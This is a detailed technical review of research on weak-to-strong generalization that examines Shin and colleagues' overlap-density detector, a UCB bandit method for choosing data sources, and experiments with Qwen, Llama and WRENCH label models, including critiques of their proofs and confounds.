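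The theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm works. It compares one overlap point and one easy-only point with the same hard-only point, all with the same label, whereas the algorithm takes the largest absolute value over many hard-only points with both labels. This gives both easy-only and overlap points many chances of an accidental high score, so detection could be better or worse than the single comparison suggests. The theorem also does not determine where the second cut will fall.

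The support for the first sign is even more idealized. Shin and colleagues assume that a hard-only point has exactly zero in every easy coordinate. Their weak model is a logistic regression with no constant term, so it gives both labels a probability of exactly 0.5 there. A threshold of 0.5 then identifies the hard-only points perfectly. But in the Gaussian model they use for the second sign, hard-only points have noise in their easy coordinates. The weak model's confidence would then vary across those points and be well above 0.5 on some of them.

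Assumption A2, that the weak model has no access to the hard pattern, implies that the model gives every point without an easy pattern the same probability, but not that its confidence on those points is low. If 80% of the reviews it learned from were positive, it might give "positive" a probability of 80% on any review where it finds no easy pattern. It would then be fairly confident on hard-only points and still well calibrated, meaning that labels it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A cut based on jumps in confidence handles this better than a fixed threshold, as long as the model is noticeably more confident when an easy pattern is present.

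### Which mistakes do the most harm

Shin and colleagues tested the effect of detection errors on artificial data, with errors they controlled. A student learned from a set of supposed overlap points, a fraction $\epsilon$ of which were actually easy-only or hard-only. These wrong points were all easy-only in one version, all hard-only in another, and half of each in a third. The experiment started with 10 supposed overlap points and added 10 at a time.

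Hard-only impostors did the most damage, sharply reducing how much the student gained from each additional batch of data. The even mixture also slowed the student down. Easy-only impostors made little difference until they reached the roughly 30% mentioned earlier.

The thousand-review example would suggest this difference, since hard-only points, unlike easy-only points, add noise about the hard pattern.

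The first threshold therefore needs more care than the second. If it is too low, some hard-only points end up in the confident group. Because they closely resemble the other hard-only points, the second step will almost certainly select them as overlap points, and they are the most harmful points to select by mistake. If the first threshold is too high, some overlap points end up in the hard-only group, and the student doesn't train on them. Their sentiment words also make easy-only points look more similar to that group, so the second step may select some easy-only points by mistake. According to the experiment, the student can tolerate a moderate number of those. When the confidences don't clearly show where to set the first threshold, it is probably safer to set it too high than too low.

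The artificial test is easier than real detection in at least one respect, because the experimenters chose the impostors without regard to the weak model's labels. In practice, the hard-only points that get past the first cut are those on which the weak model is unusually confident, and it may have given many of them the same wrong label for the same reason.

### When confidence misleads

Some evidence supports using confidence. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) filters weak labels by how consistently the weak model gives the same answer. The share of remaining labels that were correct rose steadily as the filter became stricter, so uncertain labels do tend to be worse.

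But a label can be uncertain for reasons other than a hard pattern. "Wonderful acting, dreadful script" contains two easy patterns, one positive and one negative, and a weak model might give each label 50%. A review may also be too vague for even human readers to decide. Wrong labels in the weak model's training data can also lower its confidence on a whole group of otherwise easy reviews. All of these examples would go into the hard-only group. The mixed review would be especially harmful there because it shares sentiment words with easy-only reviews and could raise their overlap scores.

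Researchers have defined difficulty in many other ways. Shin and colleagues mention closeness to a model's decision boundary, high loss, the variance of an example's gradients during training, and how many layers a network needs before it can classify the example. None of these definitions singles out examples that lack an easy pattern but contain a hard one. Low confidence doesn't either, so it is at best a proxy for having only a hard pattern.

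Confident mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose the word "treasure" in review H leads the weak model to label the review positive with a confidence of 0.90 instead of 0.58. H then goes into the confident group. Its similarity to F is 0.96, far above the 0.71 of the real overlap point D, so the algorithm selects H as its clearest overlap point. The student would learn from H that mock praise means the reviewer liked the film.

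*Trust Functions* gives reason to doubt that a model's raw confidence shows which labels are useful. In tests on five multiple-choice benchmarks, eight students trained on the supervisor's most confident labels all scored within half a percentage point of students trained on a random selection. Confidence was more informative when the researchers first showed the supervisor five solved examples. However, these supervisors had not been fine-tuned on the task. In their language experiments, Shin and colleagues did train the weak model on each task, though only by linear probing, which fits a linear classifier to a pretrained network's activations. That training may have made the model's confidence more meaningful.

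The same study found a better signal in the supervisor's last-layer activations. A small network that took them as input ranked a correct label above a wrong one about 92% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. A predictor like this could replace the first step of the detection algorithm, but it needs true labels from a related dataset. It also estimates whether a label is right, which is not quite the same as whether the example has an easy pattern.

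In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence of how often weak models are confidently wrong. They trained Llama models to prefer the safer of two chatbot replies, using four combinations of training methods on each of two datasets. A score near 1 meant that a model strongly preferred the right reply, and a score near 0 meant that it strongly preferred the wrong one. They counted a model as confidently wrong below 0.25 and as uncertain between 0.25 and 0.75.

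They reported the share of the student's errors where the student was confidently wrong and the weak model was uncertain, and a broader share that also includes errors where both were confidently wrong. The difference between the two shares is the errors where both were confidently wrong, which made up 2% to 3% of the student's errors on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and 8% to 23% on the other, HH-RLHF. These figures exclude weak-model mistakes that the student corrected or repeated with less confidence.

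The evidence is thin because it covers only eight combinations of method and data, and the students preferred the wrong reply in 47% to 56% of the test pairs, about the same as guessing. Still, the evidence suggests that the size of the problem varies a great deal between datasets, so a detection method that works on one may fail on another.

Osooli and colleagues also compared supervisors trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback with supervisors fine-tuned directly on the preferred replies. The students were all trained by the same reinforcement learning method. They measured the share of the student's errors that were confident mistakes where the supervisor was uncertain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this share was 46% with the supervisor trained by reinforcement learning and 2% with the one fine-tuned directly. On HH-RLHF the order was reversed, at 7% and 16%. They infer that a supervisor's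 training changes where it is uncertain. If so, the algorithm could find different hard-only points, and hence different overlap points, in the same data depending on how the weak model was trained.

A small set of true labels would help expose a bad first cut, because weak labels should be much less accurate below a well-placed cut than above it. The second cut is harder to check. The weak model is expected to be equally accurate on easy-only and overlap points, so true labels cannot be used to distinguish them. Without any true labels, even the overall benefit may be impossible to predict. Li and Cai proved that, for linear students, unlabeled data alone is not enough to determine whether training on weak labels will help.

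## Choosing data sources by estimated overlap

The detection algorithm estimates the overlap density of data a team already has, and the team can also use these estimates to decide which data to collect next. Suppose a team can collect 2,000 unlabeled film reviews in total from a newspaper archive, a discussion forum and a shopping site. It doesn't know which source has the most reviews that combine a plain sentiment word with irony. To find out, it has to collect some reviews from each, and every review from a poor source counts toward the 2,000.

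Shin and colleagues designed their Algorithm 1 for this situation. It estimates each source's overlap density while collecting data, and gradually shifts collection toward the source with the highest estimate. It needs no true labels, and the team doesn't have to train the student until collection is complete.

### Bandits and the upper confidence bound

Statisticians call this kind of problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts. Each pull earns some money and gives some information about that machine. The gambler may miss a better machine by always playing the one that looks best so far, but would waste money on bad machines by playing them all equally. In Algorithm 1, each data source is a machine, each pull is a batch of examples, and the payout is the share of the batch that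 the detector classifies as overlap points.

The simplest strategy is to take one batch from each source and then use only the source with the highest estimated overlap density. This is risky with small batches. If two sources have overlap densities of 50% and 40% and each batch contains 12 examples, the 40% source will appear to have the higher density about a quarter of the time, and the team would then take the rest of its data from that source.

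The *upper confidence bound*, or UCB, avoids this by adding an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate. The score of source $s$ is

$$\text{UCB}(s) = \frac{\text{detected overlap points from } s}{\text{examples from } s} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_s}}$$

where $T$ is the total number of batches the team plans to collect, $n_s$ is the number it has taken from $s$ so far, and log is the natural logarithm. The allowance halves each time $n_s$ quadruples. A source can therefore have a high score because it looks rich or because the team has hardly sampled it. If a neglected source turns out to be poor, another batch from it reduces the allowance, and its score drops.

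### The algorithm

1. Take one batch from each of the $K$ sources.
2. Label each batch with the weak model and run the overlap detector on it.
3. Compute the upper confidence bound for every source.
4. Take the next batch from the source with the highest score, label it and run the detector on it.
5. Update that source's estimate and batch count, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $T$ batches.
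6. Return all the collected examples with their weak labels, along with a list of the detected overlap points.

The version in the paper's main text runs the first $K$ batches in addition to the $T$ rounds. The detailed version in the appendix includes them in $T$, and the calculations below do the same.

Batches from poor sources stay in the collected dataset. The team could keep only the detected overlap points, but this would not recover the budget spent on the other examples.

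### Two sources over 25 rounds

Shin and colleagues ran their experiments on real tasks for 25 rounds, with two sources whose overlap densities were 0.9 and 0.1. The allowance is then $2.537/\sqrt{n_s}$. If the detector makes no mistakes and every batch matches its source's density exactly, the scores change as follows.

| Round | Batches so far (rich, poor) | Score of rich source | Score of poor source | Next batch from |
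|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1 | 3.437 | 2.637 | rich |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2.694 | 2.637 | rich |
| 5 | 3, 1 | 2.365 | 2.637 | poor |
| 10 | 7, 2 | 1.859 | 1.894 | poor |
| 19 | 15, 3 | 1.555 | 1.565 | poor |
| 25 | 20, 4 | 1.467 | 1.369 | rich |

In the rounds not listed after round 5, the rich source has the higher score. The final count is 21 batches from the rich source and 4 from the poor one, so the overlap density of the collected data is

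$$\frac{21 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.1}{25} = 77\%$$

Sampling both sources equally would give an overlap density of 50%. Over 1,000 rounds, the same calculation gives only 17 batches from the poor source and a density of 89%, close to the maximum of 90%.

The rule explores so much in a short run because the formula treats each batch as one observation. For Amazon Polarity, a dataset of product reviews, the average batch had 73 examples. If $n_s$ counted examples, the allowance after one batch would be 0.30 instead of 2.54. The rule would then take 24 of the 25 batches from the rich source, and the overlap density would be 87%. Counting batches is more cautious, which makes sense if one badly placed threshold can spoil the estimate for a whole batch.

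### What Theorem 4.3 guarantees

Theorem 4.3 concerns the *average regret*, which is how far the overlap density of the collected data falls short of the richest source's density. Write $o^*$ for the density of the richest source and $\bar o_t$ for the density of everything collected by round $t$. Then

$$E[o^* - \bar o_t] \le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{K \log T}{t}}\right)$$

The $O$ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. Over a long enough run, the expected regret goes to zero. The proof has four steps:

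1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its true mean. It implies that, with probability at least $1 - 2/T^2$, every source's estimate stays within its allowance $r_s = \sqrt{2\log T/n_s}$ throughout the run.
2. When this holds, the score of the richest source is at least $o^*$. Any source $s$ that the rule picks must have a score at least as high, but its score is at most its true density plus $2r_s$. Its density is therefore at most $2r_s$ below $o^*$.
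3. A source with $n_s$ batches adds at most $2 n_s r_s = 2\sqrt{2 n_s \log T}$ to the total shortfall. The sum over all sources is largest when each supplies the same number of batches, which gives at most $2\sqrt{2Kt\log T}$.
4. Dividing by $t$ gives the bound on the average.

In the third step, the published proof loses a factor of $\sqrt 2$ and arrives at $2\sqrt{Kt\log T}$. This doesn't affect the theorem, which leaves the constant unspecified, but it changes the bound's numerical value. The table gives the bound for the two sets of densities that Shin and colleagues tested and compares it with the regret under perfect detection.

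| | Two sources, 25 rounds | Five sources, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with the published constant | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Bound with the corrected constant | 1.44 | 1.77 |
| Regret of the UCB rule, with perfect detection | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Regret of random sampling | 0.40 | 0.54 |

An overlap density cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. With the two sources, the corrected bound drops below the regret of random sampling only after about 650 rounds. The theorem is therefore useful only for long runs, and it also assumes that the richest source never runs out of data. Using the rule over 25 or 50 rounds has to be justified by calculations like the one above and by experiments.

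### When the detector favors one source

The theorem also treats detected overlap as if it were true overlap. Suppose the detector finds a share $a$ of the real overlap points in a source and wrongly flags a share $b$ of its other points. A source with true density $o$ then appears to have a density of

$$a\,o + b\,(1-o)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every source and $a$ is larger than $b$, the errors shrink the differences between sources' estimated densities but don't change which source has the highest estimate. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, true densities of 0.9 and 0.1 would be estimated as 0.75 and 0.35. Over 25 rounds, the rule would take 18 batches from the denser source instead of 21, which would lower the collection's true overlap density from 77% to 68%.

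The outcome is worse if the errors differ between sources. For example, the forum might have a true density of 0.6, but use such unusual slang that the detector finds only 60% of its overlap points and wrongly flags no others. The shopping site might have a true density of 0.4, with the detector finding 90% of its overlap points and wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. The forum then appears to have a density of 0.36 and the shopping site 0.48. More rounds would make the rule favor the shopping site more strongly.

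Algorithm 1 makes such differences more likely because it runs the detector on each new batch separately. Each batch therefore gets its own two thresholds, even if it contains no overlap points. Setting common thresholds using examples pooled from all the sources would at least make the estimates easier to compare.

Even with a perfect detector, the rule would not account for the variety of the overlap points, and that variety matters for expansion. It would rank a source with 90% overlap points, all repeating one joke, above a source with 60% overlap points and hundreds of different jokes.

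### Five artificial sources

Shin and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data, where they could set the true overlap densities. The five sources had densities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.8, and the remaining points in each were half easy-only and half hard-only. They collected 50 batches of 100 points and compared the algorithm with random sampling and with an oracle that always drew from the source with the highest density.

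As the rounds went on, the algorithm identified the richest source more reliably, and its student generalized better than one trained on randomly sampled data. The algorithm could still have improved. According to the formula, with perfect detection it would take 27 batches from the richest source and five or six from each of the others.

| Method | Overlap density after 50 rounds | Overlap points among 5,000 examples |
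|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 26% | 1,300 |
| UCB rule | 49% | 2,455 |
| Oracle | 80% | 4,000 |

The test was fairly easy because the best source had four times the overlap density of the next best. Sources with similar densities would be harder to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one would matter less.

### Real tasks with constructed sources

The team also tested the algorithm on 19 language tasks. The weak model was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Llama 3 8B, the same pair that EleutherAI used. For each task, they used the overlap detector to divide the student's training data into two "sources" with detected overlap densities of 0.9 and 0.1. They then ran Algorithm 1 for 25 rounds and compared the result with random sampling across the two sources. Average batch sizes ranged from 12 examples on QuaRTz, a set of questions about qualitative relationships, to 98 on a Twitter sentiment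 dataset.

The main text presents two successes, on Amazon Polarity and on DREAM, a dialogue comprehension test. In both, the data chosen by the algorithm produced a better student than randomly sampled data, averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds. By the calculation above, about 1,410 of the 1,825 Amazon Polarity examples (25 batches of 73) would be overlap points under the UCB rule, compared with about 910 under random sampling.

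Shin and colleagues plot the results for all 19 tasks in the appendix but don't count how many improved. They caution that the method will not always help, because a dataset may have too few overlap points or the detector may be too noisy. Shin is more confident in his own account of the work, where he writes that the strategy "consistently identifies data sources with higher overlap density" on datasets such as these two.

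The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers created the two sources by splitting a single dataset with the same detector the algorithm uses to choose between them. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can recognize a difference the detector has already found, and that on some tasks the source with more detected overlap produces a better student. It doesn't show that the detector can compare a newspaper archive with a forum, which would also differ in topic, style and the proportion of positive reviews.

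The split may also have separated reliable labels from unreliable ones. Many of the points that the detector didn't classify as overlap were hard-only, meaning that the weak model had low confidence in their labels. If the researchers drew the non-overlap points at random, the sources would have had roughly these shares of hard-only points:

| Dataset | Hard-only share of the rich source | Hard-only share of the poor source |
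|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | 4% | 32% |
| DREAM | 7% | 67% |

A much simpler rule, choosing the source where the weak model was most confident, would probably have picked the same source in both cases. The artificial sources had a similar imbalance, with 10% hard-only points in the source richest in overlap and 40% to 48% in the others. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving two sources the same share of hard-only points, then filling the rest of one mostly with overlap points and the rest of the other mostly with easy-only points. If the student still did better with the overlap-rich source, low-confidence labels could not explain the difference.

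### Sampling and loss weighting

Algorithm 1 raises the overlap density by changing which examples go into the training set. Once they are there, the student trains on all of them in the ordinary way. An alternative would be to keep the dataset fixed and make overlap points count for more in the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i), f_{\text{weak}}(x_i)\big)$$

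Here $\ell$ measures how badly the student's prediction fits the weak label of example $i$, and $w_i$ is that example's weight. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, every weight is effectively 1. A weighted version could set $w_i$ according to the overlap score, but no published work appears to do this.

In the earlier example with 300 overlap points and 9,000 randomly labeled hard-only reviews, the correct meaning of the irony led by 270 labels on average, and the random labels typically shifted that lead by about 95. Giving each overlap point a weight of 10 would raise the lead to 2,700 and leave the shift at 95, so weighting could offset much of the noise. But the student would still see only 300 examples of irony, and the 15 wrong labels among them would also count ten times as much. A richer source would supply new examples, and so would synthetic data, which Shin and colleagues listed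 as a next step when they presented the work at ICLR.

Weights could also make the second detection threshold unnecessary, because an example with a borderline overlap score could receive a medium weight. But they could magnify the detector's worst mistakes. In the eight-review example, a confident mistake on "I will treasure the moment the lights came back on" gave that review the highest overlap score in the dataset, so it would receive the largest weight despite having the wrong label.

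*Trust Functions* cites earlier studies that selected or reweighted weakly labeled data, mostly where the training and test data came from the same domain. *DC-W2S*, the method for grading steps of biological reasoning, combines sampling with a simple form of weighting, based on label reliability rather than overlap. Several automated supervisors judge whether each step is correct. The method sorts the steps into four groups, according to whether the supervisors agree on the step and whether they tend to agree on the 20 most similar steps.

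Its sampler builds the training set one chain of reasoning at a time. At each stage, it finds the group whose share of the steps selected so far is furthest below 25%, and adds the chain with the highest proportion of steps from that group. The loss then gives each step a weight of 1 or 0, so the researchers can include or exclude whole groups. Unlike Algorithm 1, which tries to maximize a single quantity, this sampler is designed to produce an even mixture. The researchers want this balance because, in their view, a training set dominated by steps with trivial agreement, or by noisy ones, hinders weak-to-strong generalization.

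## Results on language-model and weak-supervision tasks

Shin and colleagues used a detector for overlap points to vary how many of them a training set contained, and tested whether the student's accuracy changed too. In 19 of their 28 datasets, one language model supervised another. In the other nine, a collection of simple rules supervised a small neural network. They report that accuracy generally rises with the share of detected overlap points. But the training sets with more overlap also tend to have more accurate labels, which could explain much of the rise.

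### The gain before any selection

EleutherAI's replication used this pair of language models without selecting data. The supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, has about half a billion parameters, and the student, Llama 3 8B, has about eight billion. The team fine-tuned both with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, rather than accuracy.

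The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models were not nearly perfect. The team then tried to increase the gain, mostly without success. Several attempts used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the weak labels from the strong model's activations.

| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| The student relabels the data and a fresh copy trains on the new labels, twice over | no consistent improvement |
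| The target mixes the weak label with the student's own rounded answer | better on 16 of 21 datasets, which could be chance (p = 0.135 in a paired t-test) |
| A penalty discourages uncertain answers, or the student trains only on examples it is unsure about | not convincingly better |
| The probe replaces the student | poor on many datasets, better on a few |
| The probe relabels the training data | worse than ordinary training |
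| The student skips the 10% of examples where the probe disagrees most with the weak label | worse than ordinary training |

EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's ability on these tasks. That would leave little for data selection to add, at least for this pair of models. The team also warned that its negative results might not hold for larger models.

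### Training sets with a chosen share of overlap

Shin and colleagues used the same two models on 19 of these datasets. For each dataset, they followed these steps:

1. Train the weak model and have it label the student's half of the data, as usual.
2. Run the overlap detector on the weakly labeled half. Put the detected overlap points in one group and everything else, easy-only and hard-only alike, in another.
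3. Choose one size for all the training sets.
4. Draw training sets of that size with shares of detected overlap from 0% to 100%.
5. Train a new student on each set and measure its accuracy on the test set.

The published counts suggest that the training-set size in step 3 equals the size of the smaller group. On Amazon Polarity, for instance, the detector found about 3,850 overlap points and 1,150 others, and each training set had 1,150 examples. This is the largest size that allows both a set of only overlap points and a set with none, without repeating examples.

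Each graph compares these students with reference lines for the weak model, the strong ceiling and a student trained on every weak label. That last student has the advantage of training on two to seven and a half times as many examples as the other students, depending on the language dataset.

Keeping the training set the same size improves on the artificial-data experiment, where the set grew as the team added overlap points. It does not show whether the number or the share of overlap points matters, because the two rise together when the size is fixed.

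The team trained both language models by linear probing instead of full fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues had found that linear probing is much faster and shows qualitatively similar trends, although full fine-tuning gives better results.

In the overlap test, as in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the student's network is frozen, so the weak labels can teach it which answer a hard pattern indicates but not the pattern itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which applied a setup like EleutherAI's to 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, attributes weak-to-strong gains to complementary knowledge. In its illustration, a student that scores 60% learns from a teacher that scores 70% and ends up at 75%. The graphs from the overlap test don't plot the student's accuracy before it received weak labels, so they don't show how much of its final accuracy came from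 what it already knew.

### Rules as the supervisor

The other nine datasets come from WRENCH, a benchmark for *weak supervision*. In weak supervision, several unreliable sources, often short rules, label the data, and a *label model* combines their labels into one per example. For YouTube comments, one rule might label a comment "spam" if it contains a link, while two others label it "not spam" if it mentions the song or the singer. A rule can also abstain.

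A label model gives more weight to the more accurate rules, and it can estimate their accuracy without any true labels, from how often they agree. Suppose that spam makes up half of the comments, all three rules vote on every comment, and their mistakes are independent. Let $p_i$ be the probability that rule $i$ is right, and let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$. Then

$$P(\text{rules } i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) = \frac{1 + a_i a_j}{2}$$

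If the first rule agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 58% of the time, then $a_1a_2 = a_1a_3 = 0.32$ and $a_2a_3 = 0.16$. Assuming the rules do better than chance,

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{0.16}} = 0.8$$

The first rule is therefore right 90% of the time, and the other two are right 70% of the time by the same reasoning. If the first votes "spam" and the others vote "not spam", the odds of spam are $9 \times (3/7)^2$, or about 1.65 to 1, so the label model outputs "spam" with 62% confidence despite the majority vote.

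Shin and colleagues used the label model from Snorkel, a weak-supervision system, as the weak model and a four-layer neural network as the student.

A label model fits assumption A2, that the supervisor has no access to the hard pattern, better than a small language model does. It uses only the rules' votes, so a joke that no rule tests for cannot change the label or the confidence. Low confidence can still mean either that the rules abstained, as they might on a hard-only point, or that they disagreed, which requires at least two easy patterns.

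The detector was also unstable on some of these datasets. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, it found an average of 4,485 overlap points among 10,000 IMDb film reviews, with a standard deviation of 2,621. This may be because a label model gives the same confidence to every example with the same votes, so a small shift in the first threshold could move many reviews from one group to another at once.

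### What the graphs show

Shin and colleagues publish the results of this test only as graphs. They don't say on how many datasets accuracy rises, stays flat or falls, or on how many a set made entirely of overlap points beats the full dataset. They write that on the language tasks, the student's improvement over the weak model tracks the overlap proportion "in general", and that on the WRENCH datasets, the student overtakes the label model in many tasks as the overlap density increases.

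The paper uses one language dataset and one WRENCH dataset to illustrate each of its three regimes. The shares and sizes below come from the paper's average counts.

| Regime | Dataset | Share of examples detected as overlap | Examples in each training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: student below the weak model | QuaRTz | 42% | 347 |
| | CDR | 26% | 1,108 |
| Medium: student close to the weak model | DREAM | 59% | 1,037 |
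| | IMDb | 45% | 2,469 |
| High: student approaches the strong ceiling | Amazon Polarity | 77% | 1,150 |
| | Commercial | 72% | 8,988 |

Among both the language datasets and the WRENCH datasets, the regimes vary with the share of overlap, but they also vary with the size of the training sets. QuaRTz has the smallest training sets of the 19 language datasets, and 347 examples are few for fitting a linear classifier to the thousands of activations in an eight-billion-parameter model.

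The QuaRTz results also show that a dataset's regime can vary between experiments. EleutherAI found a gain on QuaRTz with the same two models when it fine-tuned the student on all the weak labels. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. A student can rank examples better than its supervisor and still get more of them wrong if its threshold between the two answers is badly placed. Still, a poor result from a few hundred examples and a linear classifier is weak evidence about whether QuaRTz contains enough overlap for weak-to-strong generalization.

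On Anthropic HH, a dataset of chatbot conversations, changing the overlap density could have had almost no visible effect, because even the strong ceiling is barely better than chance. The graph's vertical axis, which includes that ceiling, runs only from about 50% to 52%.

The experiment on choosing data sources gives a rough idea of when overlap points alone beat a larger collection that includes them. In that experiment, the team trained one student on everything it had collected and another on just the detected overlap points. The axes of those graphs show approximately these ranges of accuracy over the 25 rounds:

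| Dataset | Student trained on everything collected | Student trained on detected overlap points only |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | 90.4–91.4% | 91.8–92.6% |
| Twitter sentiment | 74.5–76% | 76.2–77.2% |
| SciQ | 68–70% | 70–72.5% |
| BoolQ | 57–58.5% | 56–59% |
| HellaSwag | 51.2–52% | 50–51.5% |
| PAWS | 58–62% | 56–60% |

On the first three datasets, students did better after the team discarded part of the data. This is good evidence that the detector selects useful examples, since training on less data would normally make students worse. On HellaSwag and PAWS, discarding data seems to have hurt. The detector found fewer overlap points in PAWS than in any other 5,000-example language dataset, so the second student had little to learn from. On HellaSwag, both students scored close to chance, and the weak model's confidence may not have been closely related to whether its labels were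 right.

### More overlap also means better labels

The overlap test has the same weakness as the test with constructed data sources. Every example with a low-confidence label is in the non-overlap group, so replacing non-overlap points with detected overlap points removes low-confidence labels from the training set, whether or not the new points contain a hard pattern.

The size of this effect depends on how many non-overlap points are hard-only, which varies widely. The table gives average detected counts for three language datasets and two from WRENCH.

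| Dataset | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlap | Hard-only share of the non-overlap points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity | 744 | 407 | 3,850 | 35% |
| PAWS | 1,808 | 2,529 | 663 | 58% |
| Anthropic HH | 296 | 2,729 | 1,976 | 90% |
| CDR | 191 | 2,916 | 1,108 | 94% |
| Tennis | 680 | 77 | 2,723 | 10% |

On 15 of the 19 language datasets, more than half of the non-overlap points are hard-only. On eight of the nine WRENCH datasets, at least three-quarters are.

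Suppose the detector sorts every example correctly, and let $\alpha$ be the share of overlap points in a training set and $h$ the hard-only share of the non-overlap points. If the team draws examples at random from each group, the expected accuracy of the weak labels in the training set is

$$1 - \varepsilon_1 - (1-\alpha)\,h\,(\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1)$$

With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$, $\varepsilon_2 = 0.4$ and the PAWS value of $h$, the labels are 72.5% correct when the training set has no overlap points and 90% correct when it has only overlap points. Almost any student would do better with the second set. Accuracy would rise in much the same way if the detector's second step picked confident examples at random.

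A large $h$ can accompany a small difference in label accuracy. Anthropic HH has the highest $h$ of any language dataset, but its weak labels are close to chance throughout. If the weak model is right 52% of the time overall and 50% on low-confidence examples, it is right only about 54% of the time on high-confidence examples.

On Tennis, by contrast, nearly all non-overlap points are easy-only, so raising the overlap density should hardly change label accuracy. A clear performance gain on Tennis would therefore be better evidence that overlap helps than one on CDR. But the Tennis counts are among the least stable, with an average of 680 easy-only points and a standard deviation of 706, so the comparison set in some runs must have had a very different makeup from the average.

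The labels on hard-only points should also be bad under the overlap account, so both explanations predict that a student will do better with overlap points than with hard-only points. The two explanations differ on easy-only points, which should work just as well as overlap points if only correct labels matter.

EleutherAI's filtering result counts slightly against the simpler explanation. If cleaner labels were enough, discarding the most suspicious ones should have helped, and it didn't. But the filter relied on probes that often performed badly, so it may have discarded many correct labels. Filtering also made the training set smaller, whereas the overlap test kept the size fixed.

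### Overlap against easy-only points

A fairer test would leave out the low-confidence examples. One student would train on detected overlap points and another on the same number of detected easy-only points, with equally accurate labels in both sets. These benchmarks include the true labels, so the experimenters could measure the accuracy of the weak labels in each set and randomly drop a few correctly or incorrectly labeled points until the accuracies matched. They would also have to match class proportions, since confident labels may favor one class.

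They should then score both students separately on the test examples where the weak model has low confidence. If the overlap account is right, the first student will do better on these examples, and the two will do about equally well on easy-only examples. If the students did equally well everywhere, label accuracy would be enough to explain the published graphs.

The data for this test already exist, since the detector found an average of at least 600 points of each kind on 12 of the 19 language datasets. Shin and colleagues report no such comparison on real data, and it isn't clear whether anyone else has run one. On artificial data, however, they found that adding more easy-only points did not improve performance on hard-only test points.

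Matching label accuracy might not be enough. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels that had the same error rate as a weak model but different patterns of errors. One set had errors on random examples, another on the longest prompts, and another on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident. Students trained on these sets generalized very differently. They quickly learned to reproduce errors on the longest prompts, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. If the mistakes on easy-only points are more regular than those on overlap points, this could explain a difference between the two students.

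Even if overlap points clearly outperformed other training points, that would not show that they contain both easy and hard patterns. The detector selects them for resembling low-confidence examples, so they would presumably also resemble the low-confidence test examples. Training on examples close to the test examples tends to help, whether or not they contain both patterns. The expansion theorem requires only this kind of closeness and a robust student, so the result would support the theorem more directly than the explanation based on easy and hard patterns.

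Burns and colleagues also ran an experiment without label errors. They rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently got it right, then trained models on equal-sized sets with true labels, some of which included harder examples than others. Accuracy generally rose as harder examples were included. The choice of training examples therefore matters even when every label is correct. The result also suggests that the low-confidence examples in the overlap test did harm because of their labels, not their difficulty.

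In the same experiment, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. The easy sets would have contained both overlap points and easy-only points, since a small model gets both kinds right. The large models' success could have come from either kind, so it doesn't show that overlap is unnecessary.

Results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. The team fine-tuned models on the correct first moves of puzzles rated easy for people, for example below 1,200 Elo. These models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher, but on puzzles above 2,000 they did about the same as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Correct labels on easy puzzles were not enough to teach the hardest ones. The overlap account would predict this if the easy puzzles rarely contained the patterns that the hard ones require. However, nobody sorted the puzzles by pattern, so a simple difference in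 difficulty would explain the result equally well.

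## How far the results carry to other models, tasks and data

All the language results in the previous section came from one supervisor and one student. Every task was classification, and both models' training data came from the same datasets. How widely overlap matters depends on whether overlap points found with one model help another, whether the effect appears on other kinds of task, and whether it survives when the student's training data differ from the supervisor's. Shin and colleagues tested only the first of these.

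### Other models

Shin and colleagues repeated their weak-supervision experiment with XGBoost as the student instead of a neural network. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors of the trees before it. The supervisor was again the Snorkel label model, which combines the votes of simple rules. The overlap detector compared raw inputs instead of a network's activations. Accuracy still tended to rise with the share of detected overlap points, but the graphs were noisier than before, and the paper gives no exact numbers for these results.

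The XGBoost experiment tests detected overlap directly. In the language experiments, Llama 3 may have learned the hard patterns in pre-training. XGBoost has no pre-training, so it had to learn those patterns from the weak labels unless the input features already encoded them. The trend therefore doesn't seem to require a large pretrained network. More accurate labels could still explain it, because the detector again put every low-confidence label in the non-overlap group.

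In a second experiment, the team found the overlap points with a four-layer neural network, then trained XGBoost on them and saw a similar trend. Shin and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that overlap is a hidden property of the data, and that overlap points found with one model can therefore be reused with another.

That hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of easy and hard patterns. One example is the review "Dreadful. Doctors should prescribe it for insomnia."

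| Supervisor can use | Student can use | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|
| sentiment words | sentiment words and irony | overlap |
| sentiment words and irony | sentiment words and irony | easy-only |
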